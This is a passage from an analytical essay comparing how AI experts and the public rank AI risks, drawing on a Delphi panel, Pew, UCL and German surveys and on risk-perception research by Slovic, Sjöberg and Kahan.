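The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Most expected at least substantial harm, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed widely, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. The researchers set a consensus threshold for other questions, such as who is responsible for each risk, but not for severity, because they considered such thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions.

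### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. Treating these thresholds as equivalent values a life at $100,000. Political harms are just as hard to place on the scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They reply that comparing such different harms requires a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find and tested it on six experts. Agreeing on a better one, they say, would take a separate Delphi study.

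The financial threshold is the most problematic because ordinary economic change can reach it. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's work at $100,000 would count as a catastrophic loss, even in a society that was flourishing overall. The same expert asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale doesn't cover. The gap appeared after the pilot test, when the researchers raised the catastrophic minimum from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They didn't add a sixth level to fill the gap because they decided it would burden the experts without making the answers much more precise.

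Experts could also differ on whether to add up losses over time. A comment on AI-enabled scams puts the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, steady losses from fraud can reach the same level as a pandemic that kills millions. Someone who had a single disaster in mind would rate fraud much lower, even if they agreed on all the facts.

Some experts were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so that fewer of them receive transplants. It was unclear whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the likely alternative would have prevented. That choice could change the rating considerably if the alternative is a blood test that these patients' insurance won't cover.

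### Who rated each risk

Experts rated severity only for risks in which they said they had expertise, so each score came from a different group, ranging from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues wanted ratings from people who understood each risk, but they acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. If so, the difference between two scores would partly reflect how prone each field is to worry.

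The experts judged their own expertise generously, each claiming knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks on average. As a result, the groups overlap, which reduces the problem of comparing separate fields, but some ratings came from people with only a general knowledge of the risk.

Recruitment may have raised the scores too. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through referrals, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or responded to appeals in professional networks. People alarmed by AI have more reason to complete a survey about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe. Only 12 experts reported working in government and nine at a leading AI company, so the panel mostly reflects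 the views of researchers.

### The gap with forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability of precisely defined events. Saeri and colleagues report that their estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Saeri and colleagues reply that the tournaments used much stricter definitions. One tournament required 800 million deaths, while the panel required one million deaths or an equivalent loss of another kind. Because the definitions differ so much, the gap between the groups doesn't show that either was wrong.

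They also report that the panel's judgments were broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is weak support, because an estimate of 10 percent would then be consistent with anything from 1 to 100 percent. The platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and 1,000 deaths would be severe rather than catastrophic on the panel's scale. The researchers concede that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, but they chose experts because rating 24 technical risks takes specialist knowledge.

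Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, said in the press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. His comparison depends on reading the panel's 10 percent as a real frequency, but he and his colleagues write in a footnote that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that small changes to the scale's definitions could move individual risks across the 10 percent line, so the count of 18 is approximate.

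## Where public and expert priorities on AI differ

The Delphi panel consisted entirely of experts, so its results can't show whether the public would rank the same 24 risks differently. Several other surveys have asked both groups about AI, and all found that the public is more worried. That finding is of limited use to a regulator, because the public could be more worried than experts overall and still worry most about the same risks.

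Suppose that for every AI risk, the share of people who are very worried is 20 points higher among the public than among experts. With this gap in level, the groups would disagree about how much attention AI deserves compared with housing or crime, but they would rank AI risks in the same order. There is a gap in order when the groups put different risks at the top, which can happen even if both are equally worried on average. Within AI policy, it matters whose ranking governs only if there is a gap in order.

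### Seven concerns in two American surveys

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked both groups many of the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel recruited from randomly selected home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 US-based experts, who were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew had no reliable figures on the whole profession to weight the experts' answers against, so the expert results describe only the people who replied.

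The public was much more concerned about AI than the experts were. Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. About 35 percent of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with about 20 percent of the experts.

Both groups also said how concerned they were about seven specific issues. The table shows the share who were extremely or very concerned. Some of these figures may be a point off because each is the sum of two rounded figures. The last column shows the square of the difference between the two groups' ranks.

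| Concern | Public | Public rank | Experts | Expert rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 1 | 65% | 2 | 1 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 2 | 59% | 3 | 1 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 3 | 70% | 1 | 4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 4 | 52% | 5 | 1 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 5 | 37% | 6 | 1 |
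| Job loss | 56% | 6 | 25% | 7 | 1 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 7 | 55% | 4 | 9 |

The public and the experts differ most in their level of concern about job loss, with a 31-point gap in the share who are highly concerned, yet both groups rank it near the bottom. Bias highly concerns 55 percent of each group, but it ranks fourth among the experts' concerns and last among the public's. Comparing only the percentages would therefore mislead someone setting priorities, because the groups' rankings are closer on job loss than on bias.

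A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. To calculate the most common version, Spearman's, we add up the squared differences in the last column, which gives 18. We then multiply by 6, divide by n × (n² − 1), where n is the number of items, and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (7 × 48) = 1 − 108 ÷ 336 = 0.68.

The rank correlation would be 1 if the two orders were identical, −1 if they were exactly opposite, and near 0 if they were unrelated. Raising every public percentage by 20 points would not change it, because it is calculated only from the ranks.

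A result of 0.68 means the two orders are fairly similar. The seven concerns form 21 possible pairs, and the public and the experts agree on which concern is more worrying in 16 of them. All five disagreements involve inaccurate information or bias, so the two groups rank the other five concerns in the same order.

The correlation is uncertain, though. Four of the public's percentages fall between 55 and 58, and the survey's margin of error is 1.6 points, so those four could easily change places. Depending on their order, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.89. Counting only people who were "extremely" concerned raises it to about 0.77, because bias then ranks joint fifth for the public and fifth for the experts. With so few items, about one in 18 random orderings would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the public's does.

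Pew's list also leaves out most of what worried the Delphi panel. Of the five risks the panel rated most severe, only false information has a close equivalent among Pew's seven concerns. Pew didn't ask how concerned people were about weapons, cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, reckless competition between developers or the concentration of power. The surveys therefore suggest that experts and the public broadly agree on the order of some everyday harms, but they don't show how either group would rank risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

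### What AI researchers say worries them

A larger survey of researchers gives similar results for everyday harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that researchers' opinions would differ markedly from the public's. The team, based at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the final dataset contains 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited. Respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organisations.

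The researchers chose from a list of possible harms that the UK's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups' top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. In the Pew surveys, both groups also shared the same top three concerns, though in a different order, and those concerns were similarly about false information, personal data and deception.

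The groups were much further apart on benefits. Among the British public, 36 percent did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1 percent of the researchers. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 28 percent of the public said the risks were greater, compared with 9 percent of the researchers.

These comparisons are looser than Pew's because the researchers were surveyed worldwide in 2024, while the public was surveyed only in the UK in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the others on any major issue. This addresses the difference in countries but not the year between the surveys, during which many people tried an AI chatbot for the first time.

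The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand, placing some in more than one. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came to 3.4 percent.

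O'Donovan and colleagues call the last figure a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to long-term, speculative risks. The figure does show that few AI researchers volunteer extinction as their greatest worry, but it depends on how the team drew its categories. The team separately counted answers about alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Grouping all of these with existential risk would bring the total to as much as 12 percent, more than any single category, but some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. The same kind of grouping would make misuse larger still, since by the team's count nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

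A question about the single greatest worry also leaves out second choices. If every researcher considered extinction the second most worrying thing about AI, none would name it. The same question can make job loss look more prominent, since it ranked fourth among these researchers' worries but last among the Pew experts' concerns. Both results can be true, because a risk that most experts worry little about can still be the greatest worry of a minority. In the Pew survey, 7 percent of experts were extremely concerned about job loss, almost the same as the share of researchers who named it here.

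### Which experts a survey asks

The Delphi panel and the London survey both reached large numbers of people with professional knowledge of AI, but the two groups ranked the risks differently. Power centralisation was the second most common top concern among the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed, but it came 13th in the London survey, with 3.9 percent. The groups were closer on their greatest worry, since the panel's top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, would mostly count as malicious use, the top concern in the London survey.

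Some of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. The panel picked three items from a printed list, which can remind people of risks they wouldn't have thought of, while the London researchers wrote down one worry in their own words. The panel had also just spent weeks rating AI risks. So we can't tell from these two surveys alone how much of the difference comes from the choice of experts.

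Comparisons within the London survey avoid this problem because everyone answered the same question. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. A panel of AGI sceptics would therefore rank hype near the top, and a panel of believers would rank it much lower.

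Priorities also vary by gender and employer. Bias was the main worry for 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men, and only 18 percent of the researchers were women. Pew Research Center found that women among its experts were also far more worried than men about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. In the London survey, researchers at companies worried more than university researchers about hype and jobs, and almost none of them named the environment.

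Anyone who says that "experts" put a given AI risk first should therefore say which experts. Many members of the Delphi panel presumably chose their work because the risks of AI concerned them. The London survey recruited from everyone who writes AI papers, including people who improve image recognition and rarely think about AI's social effects. The Delphi panelists have probably thought harder about which risks matter most, but the London respondents are less likely to have chosen their work because of their views on that question.

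### Seventy-one statements about the future

The longest list of statements about AI that both the public and experts have rated comes from Germany. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public, selected to match the population by age, gender, social status and region, and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 randomly drawn statements on how likely they were, how risky for the respondent personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. *AI & Society* published a peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in April 2026.

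In the preprint, as in the other surveys, the levels of public and expert ratings differed clearly. The public's average rating for risk was 35 and the experts' was 19. For usefulness, the public averaged −5 and the experts 15.

The order was much more similar. Across the 71 statements, the two groups' overall judgments had a correlation of 0.86. Brauner and colleagues don't report a correlation for risk, but the one calculated from their published averages is about 0.80. Both correlations use the ratings themselves, not just the ranks. Some statements on which the groups agreed and disagreed about risk appear below.

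| In 10 years, AI… | Public risk rating | Public rank of 71 | Expert risk rating | Expert rank of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 1 | 78 | 1 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 2 | 65 | 6 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 3 | 72 | 3 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 65 | 4 | 40 | 21 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 8 | 44 | 18 |
| independently writes news | 50 | 14 | 70 | 4 |
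| destroys many jobs | 49 | 18 | 46 | 16 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 35= | 62 | 7 |

Both groups ranked criminal misuse first, but experts rated it and warfare as riskier than the public did. Experts see less risk in AI on average, but their ratings are more spread out. They consider many uses of AI safe and worry more than the public about a few.

The results for jobs and bias match Pew's. The German public and experts rank job losses about equally high, but AI that favours certain groups is among the experts' ten greatest risks and in the middle of the public's list. Two studies, using different questions in different countries, have now found that experts rank bias much higher than the public does, which makes this the best-supported difference in ranking in these surveys.

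In this study the public ranked loss of control eighth, while the experts ranked it 18th and thought it much less likely than the public did. The experts were academics from the general field of AI rather than specialists in AI risk, and a different group might well have answered differently. But the result is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that experts worry about AI escaping human control while the public worries about jobs and scams.

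The expert sample is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through addresses published by journals and conferences, and 77 of the 119 experts were from Germany. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the other 62 said they had basic knowledge or were well informed. Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one, and their answers varied widely. Chance alone could therefore move a statement's average by about 20 points in either direction, so small differences in rank mean little.

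It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Experts gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 31, below the 42 they gave to AI writing scientific articles independently. They probably rated extinction lower because they thought it improbable (they put its likelihood at −76), since they can't have thought it would do them less personal harm. The list is therefore closer to a ranking by expected harm than by severity, although nobody asked the participants to calculate anything, and they may have combined likelihood and harm in different ways.

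### How much risk counts against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated the weight that each group gives to risk when judging AI overall. They fitted an equation that predicts a person's average overall rating from that person's average ratings for risk and benefit:

- Experts: overall = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: overall = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If a member of the public sees ten points more risk in AI, their predicted overall rating falls by 3.6 points, compared with about 2 points for an expert. The researchers summarise this as risk counting about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for experts.

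It would be natural to conclude that the public judges AI more harshly because it gives risk more weight, but the equations don't support this. If we put the public's average ratings, 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit, into the experts' equation, we get

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) = −10.1 − 6.8 − 3.2 = −20.1.

The public's overall rating of AI was −19.7. Applying the experts' equation to the public's average ratings of risk and benefit gives an equally negative result. The two groups' averages differ because the public sees more risk and less benefit in AI than experts do.

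The difference in weights also depends on whether the researchers compare people or statements. The equations above compare people, and show whether those who see more risk in AI generally are more negative about it. A second analysis compares the 71 statements, and shows whether developments seen as riskier get worse ratings. In that analysis, the weight on risk was nearly the same for experts (0.48) and the public (0.50). Setting priorities means choosing among risks, so the second analysis is more relevant here, and it gives little reason to think that experts discount risk more than the public does.

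### Groups of opinion within each population

Averages can also hide disagreement inside each group. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public in a 2025 article in the Journal of Risk Research. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues report the sizes of the five groups:

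| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent group, which sees both high risks and high benefits in AI, was the largest among scientists and about twice as common among them as among the public. This qualifies the finding that experts are more positive about AI, because only a fifth of the scientists were simply positive and twice as many were ambivalent. Asking people whether they are more excited or more concerned can't distinguish ambivalent scientists from people who feel little of either.

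The public is no more uniform than the experts. Almost half fell into the ambiguous group, the largest, and a quarter were sceptics. A minister who promised to follow the public's priorities would still have to decide how to count these groups' views, just as one who followed the experts would have to decide which experts to ask.

### Whether the order has changed

All the comparisons so far use answers from 2025 or earlier, and most are from 2023 and 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so both groups' priorities may have changed.

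The level of public concern about AI can change quickly. In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then rose to 52 percent in 2023 and was 51 percent in 2024. But Pew asked about the seven specific concerns only once in that period, so the surveys don't show whether the order of those concerns changed too.

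In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults about a concern that wasn't on the 2024 list, that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. It found that 51 percent were extremely or very concerned about this, while only 21 percent were as concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI. The 51 percent would put loss of skills last on the 2024 list, four points below bias. But that gap is too small to support a ranking, because the polls were ten months apart and only the 2025 question asked about concern "for society". A poll in one country also doesn't show how people elsewhere would rank these risks.

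The public may rank loss of skills higher among AI risks than experts do. Half of American adults were highly concerned about it, but only 2.3 percent of the London researchers named it as their main worry. These figures don't establish a difference in ranking, because one survey asked for a rating and the other for a single choice. That would require asking both groups the same question.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that put the same questions to 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people trade survey answers. The results show how much the choice of lay people matters too. Of the public, 90 percent opposed training AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 64 percent of practitioners. In the London researchers' comparison, the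 experts were the more supportive of consent, with 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers wanting companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 percent of the British public in a separate poll. A quarter of that public sample answered "don't know", which may explain most of the difference, whereas people who volunteer for a survey about AI on Reddit are likely to have made up their minds already.

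None of these studies gave the public the Delphi panel's list of 24 risks. Pew asked both groups identical questions, but about only seven concerns. The German study covered far more, but the experts answered in English and the public in German, and each person saw about a fifth of the statements. The London survey took its list of harms from a poll of one country's public a year earlier. A proper test would have both groups rate all 24 risks in the same month, on the same scale of harm, and pick their top three. The risks would need careful descriptions, since few people outside the field could say what "competitive dynamics" means, and the wording could affect the ranking.

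## Why the rankings differ

The best-supported difference in the AI surveys is that experts rank bias higher than the public does. Experts may know of more cases in which AI has treated people unfairly, or they may care more about unfairness. The reason matters because evidence can correct a belief about how often unfair treatment happens, but it can't settle how much unfairness should count compared with deaths or lost money.

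### Beliefs and weights

A simple model keeps these explanations apart. Give each risk a score for each of its features, multiply each score by the weight of that feature, and add the results. With two features, harm and unfairness, the formula is

risk score = weight on harm × harm + weight on unfairness × unfairness.

Suppose experts and the public compare the risk of someone using AI to carry out an attack with the risk of AI causing job losses. Each risk's features are scored from 0 to 10, and all the numbers here are invented.

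| | Attack: harm | Attack: unfairness | Job loss: harm | Job loss: unfairness | Weight on harm | Weight on unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Public | 6 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the experts, the attack scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 and job loss scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. For the public, the attack scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and job loss scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5. The experts would therefore work on the attack first, while the public would start with job loss.

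The groups differ in both their beliefs and their weights, so we can exchange one at a time to see which is responsible.

| Beliefs | Weights | Attack | Job loss | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | 7.0 | 5.4 | Attack |
| Public's | Experts' | 5.4 | 7.2 | Job loss |
| Experts' | Public's | 5.5 | 6.0 | Job loss |
| Public's | Public's | 4.5 | 7.5 | Job loss |

Either difference alone reverses the experts' order. Even if a government information campaign persuaded the public of everything the experts believe, job loss would still rank first, although its lead would shrink from 3.0 points to 0.5. The attack would rank first only if the public also raised its weight on harm from 0.5 to more than about 0.57.

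Changing the public's values without changing its beliefs would do even less to change its ranking. The public thinks job loss is both more harmful and more unfair than the attack, so it would rank job loss first however it weighed harm against unfairness.

The model assumes that people decide how harmful something is before they decide how much they mind it. Much of the research on risk perception suggests that they don't always decide in that order.

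### Risks to oneself and risks to everyone

The two groups may also be answering different questions. In 1987, Allen suggested in EPA Journal that experts counted harm across all of society while the public thought about personal exposure. The polls on hazardous waste don't fit this explanation well. Allen himself thought the most obvious reason for the gap was that the public lacked the task force's information, and he noted that all the experts had been surprised by at least some of their own findings.

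For some hazards, people rate the risk to themselves differently from the risk to others. In *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, the Swedish risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg (1996) reported that most people consider alcohol a small risk to themselves but a considerable one to others. A survey that asked how risky drinking is, without saying for whom, would be hard to interpret.

With AI, it seems to matter less whether a question asks about personal or societal risk. In a German study, Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate the risk of each development both to themselves and to society. The two sets of ratings were so strongly correlated, among both experts and the public, that the researchers dropped the question about society from their analysis. People may still think the danger to society is greater overall, but asking about it would probably have ranked the developments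 in much the same order.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and colleagues, who ran the study of 30 hazards, also tried to find out what lay people considered besides annual deaths. Their psychometric studies ask people to rate each hazard on several scales, such as whether those exposed chose the risk, whether they can control it and how well science understands it. The researchers then average the ratings and look for scales that rise and fall together. Most scales fall into two clusters. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new or poorly understood.

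Nuclear power scores highly on both dread and unfamiliarity. In the model, these are extra features that the public gives weight to and experts give little or none. Allen gave a similar explanation for hazardous waste, which intrudes on people who never agreed to it, stays in groundwater for a long time, offers its neighbours no obvious benefit and can usually be blamed on a company. Indoor air pollution lacks that drama and comes from products that people like.

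Sjöberg objected that the psychometric model explains only about 20 percent of the variation in how risky individuals think something is, and even less, perhaps 15 percent, of the variation in whether they tolerate a risk or want it reduced. The model looks much stronger when researchers use group averages, because averaging removes disagreements between individuals.

Sjöberg's figures are a serious problem for predicting whether a particular person will oppose a nuclear power station. They matter less for explaining a public ranking, which is made of averages. But Sjöberg also doubts that dread and newness are the right features. In his research, opposition to nuclear waste sites depended mostly on whether people thought the hazard was unnatural. Sjöberg (2006) argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that newness carries little weight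 and that researchers had not measured dread properly.

Sjöberg's model of attitudes to nuclear waste has three parts: a person's attitude to nuclear power, a specific fear of radiation and a general sensitivity to risk, which is how much the person tends to worry about risks of any kind. Differences in general sensitivity could explain why one group is more worried than another about AI, but they would raise or lower all the ratings together without changing their order.

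The psychometric account roughly predicts that the public will rank loss of control higher than experts do. Unemployment is an old and familiar danger, while an AI system that escapes human control is new and hard to imagine stopping. The German public did rank loss of control higher, but the survey didn't measure dread or unfamiliarity. The experts' belief that loss of control was unlikely could explain the difference by itself.

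### What people remember and what they hear

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. It leads them to overestimate dramatic causes of death that make the news and underestimate those that kill people one at a time. This is an error in beliefs, so accurate figures ought to reduce it.

In Sjöberg's survey of attitudes to radiation ten years after the Chernobyl reactor accident, for example, Swedes estimated that the accident had killed 300 people, far more than the official figure. They also expected many more people to get cancer from it than experts did. The death estimate is hard to judge because respondents might reasonably have included people who would die of cancer later.

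The theory of social amplification is an attempt to explain how some events become prominent. Journalists, campaigners and officials select and interpret news of an accident before most people hear about it, and people then repeat it to each other. Protests and new laws follow, which also become news. The disruption of the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident is one example. The same process can make a danger seem smaller, as may have happened with radon, where reporters have no explosion to describe and no one to blame. The theory is better at explaining such cases afterwards than at predicting which events will become prominent.

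Research on AI coverage only partly supports the idea that the news has made people afraid. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of AI articles in the New York Times, which found more optimism than pessimism, although worries about control and ethics were growing. They also cite Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and found more coverage and a more negative tone after it. American concern about AI rose sharply around the same time. The headlines may have caused some of that rise, but millions of people were also trying the technology.

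Experts can amplify perceived risks too. Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that public statements by experts had raised concern about existential threats from AI even though no disaster had occurred. If they are right, some of the public's fear of uncontrollable AI began with a group of experts. Publicity would then move the public's ranking closer to that group's and further from that of AI researchers who consider the danger remote.

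### Worldviews

Publicity affects people differently depending on their values. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Later researchers developed this idea into cultural cognition, the theory that people form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their worldviews.

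*Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (Kahan, 2008) describes how Americans' fears typically vary with their values. Egalitarians, who distrust differences in wealth and status, worry about pollution and nuclear power. Individualists, who value free markets, tend to dismiss those dangers but fear that gun control will leave law-abiding people defenceless. People who value hierarchy and tradition worry about drugs and other behaviour that breaks social norms.

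The same news can make different people afraid of opposite things. After a school shooting, egalitarians remember the dead children and become more worried about guns. Individualists and hierarchists remember that the law prohibited staff from bringing guns that might have stopped the killer, and become more worried about gun control. Both groups use the example that comes most easily to mind, but their values affect which example that is.

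Researchers disagree about how strongly worldviews affect risk perception. Kahan cites an American survey of 1,800 people in which worldviews predicted perceptions of various risks better than any other individual characteristic. Sjöberg reported that scales based on Douglas and Wildavsky's theory explained about 5 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and at most 10 percent in a few cases. Both findings can be right, since the best single predictor may still explain very little. The surveys also used different scales.

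Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues also tested whether information makes people rely less on their feelings. They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices, because few Americans knew about it. About 80 percent of their subjects had heard little or nothing of it, yet close to 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on subjects who already knew something about nanotechnology, the opposite of what we would expect if feelings were a substitute for knowledge. Feelings and worldviews also explained more of the variation in opinion among subjects who received information first than among those who didn't.

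Kahan says the experiment is definitely not conclusive. He believes people need some information before they can tell how a technology relates to their values, but the results could also mean that people with strong feelings about a subject pay more attention to it and so know more. This alternative can't easily explain the results for people who received information during the experiment.

Worldviews explain disagreement within the public better than disagreement between the public and experts. Experts also have worldviews, and if both groups had the same mix of egalitarians and individualists, worldviews would shift their average rankings by about the same amount. Cultural cognition could explain a gap between the groups only if people with certain worldviews were more likely to become experts, or if professional training weakened the influence of worldviews on risk judgments.

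### Whether experts really judge differently

All these explanations assume that experts and the public generally judge risks differently. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts' judgments differ from the public's or are more accurate.

The experts differed from the lay participants in more than expertise. Women worry more than men about most risks, and people with lower incomes and less education also tend to rate most risks higher. None of the studies had matched the groups on such characteristics. A later comparison had the same flaw. It covered the millennium bug, a computer fault that programmers feared would cause failures in the year 2000. Among the experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 percent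 of the lay group. These differences might have made the experts less worried than the lay group, whatever they knew about computers.

Comparisons on AI also involve experts and members of the public who differ in more than expertise. In the German study, 93 of the 119 experts were men and their median age was about 36, while the public sample was roughly half women and had a median age of 51. These differences weaken the assumption that experts rank risks differently because of what they know. The difference in ranking is still real, and a government that asks AI experts for advice will get the opinions of a group that is mostly male and highly educated.

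In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared how accurately insurance underwriters and university students judged life-threatening events. They knew of only one earlier study that had checked the accuracy of experts' risk judgments, and its experts were a mixed group of 15. The underwriters did better than the students on several measures, but only modestly, and both groups made the same kinds of error.

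Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) compared more closely matched groups in *Aviation Risk Perception*. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and flying school. The pilots averaged about 2,400 hours of flight and the trainees 55. The pilots' ratings agreed better with how often the incidents happened, which suggests that experience does improve judgment. The pilots were also about 11 years older on average, so age could account for some of the difference.

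The trainees and pilots differed more in how high they rated the incidents than in how they ranked them. The trainees rated five of the 13 incidents significantly higher, including electrical failures, which they rated 50 and the pilots rated 30. But the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 calculated from the published averages. The largest difference in rank was for main rotor blade failure, which the trainees placed second and the pilots seventh.

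These pilots had unusually good opportunities to learn. After every accident, a committee investigated and sent a report to every unit, where the pilots discussed it. Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed that experts judge well when a task resembles their normal work and they find out whether their past judgments were right. Where neither condition holds, Bolger and Wright saw no reason to expect professionals to judge better than people with no experience. Nobody can check past judgments about an AI takeover, although detailed investigations of smaller failures could provide some of the missing feedback.

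According to Sjöberg's 2006 paper, experts resemble the public in both the level and the structure of their risk perceptions, except that they see drastically less risk than the public does in hazards they are responsible for assessing or managing. In his Swedish research, experts on nuclear waste were much less worried than the public about waste but rated non-nuclear hazards about the same. They also agreed with the public about radon in homes, even though radon is a radiation hazard too.

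His position has changed somewhat, since in 1996 he also wrote that experts rate the dangers of smoking and drinking higher than the public does. If the exception holds for AI, we would expect people who build AI systems to be less worried about them than the public is, as the AI researchers in most surveys are. That could be because they know how the systems work, because familiar things seem safer, or because people who fear a technology seldom choose to build it. The exception would also mean that regulators shouldn't treat developers' ratings of their own products as typical of expert opinion.

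### Errors or values

Researchers also disagree about whether the public's distinctive views of risk are mistakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that many of them are. Frightened people, for example, think about how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He concluded that governments should give more authority to experts whom politicians can't easily influence, and that these experts should compare the costs and benefits of regulation.

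In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied to Sunstein that many of the fears he calls irrational express cultural values. If so, experts who exclude those fears from their analysis exclude the public's idea of a good society along with its factual errors. After Sunstein answered, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular perceptions as the result of limited reasoning.

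The critics' argument is strongest in cases like Kahan's example of nuclear waste. Some people object to leaving dangerous waste for future generations. An analyst might reply that those generations will probably find a solution, and add that probability to the calculation. But people who think it is wrong to impose the problem at all have not misjudged the probability. Gun control is similar. In a survey Kahan cites, 87 percent of people who opposed stricter gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if doing so greatly reduced crime.

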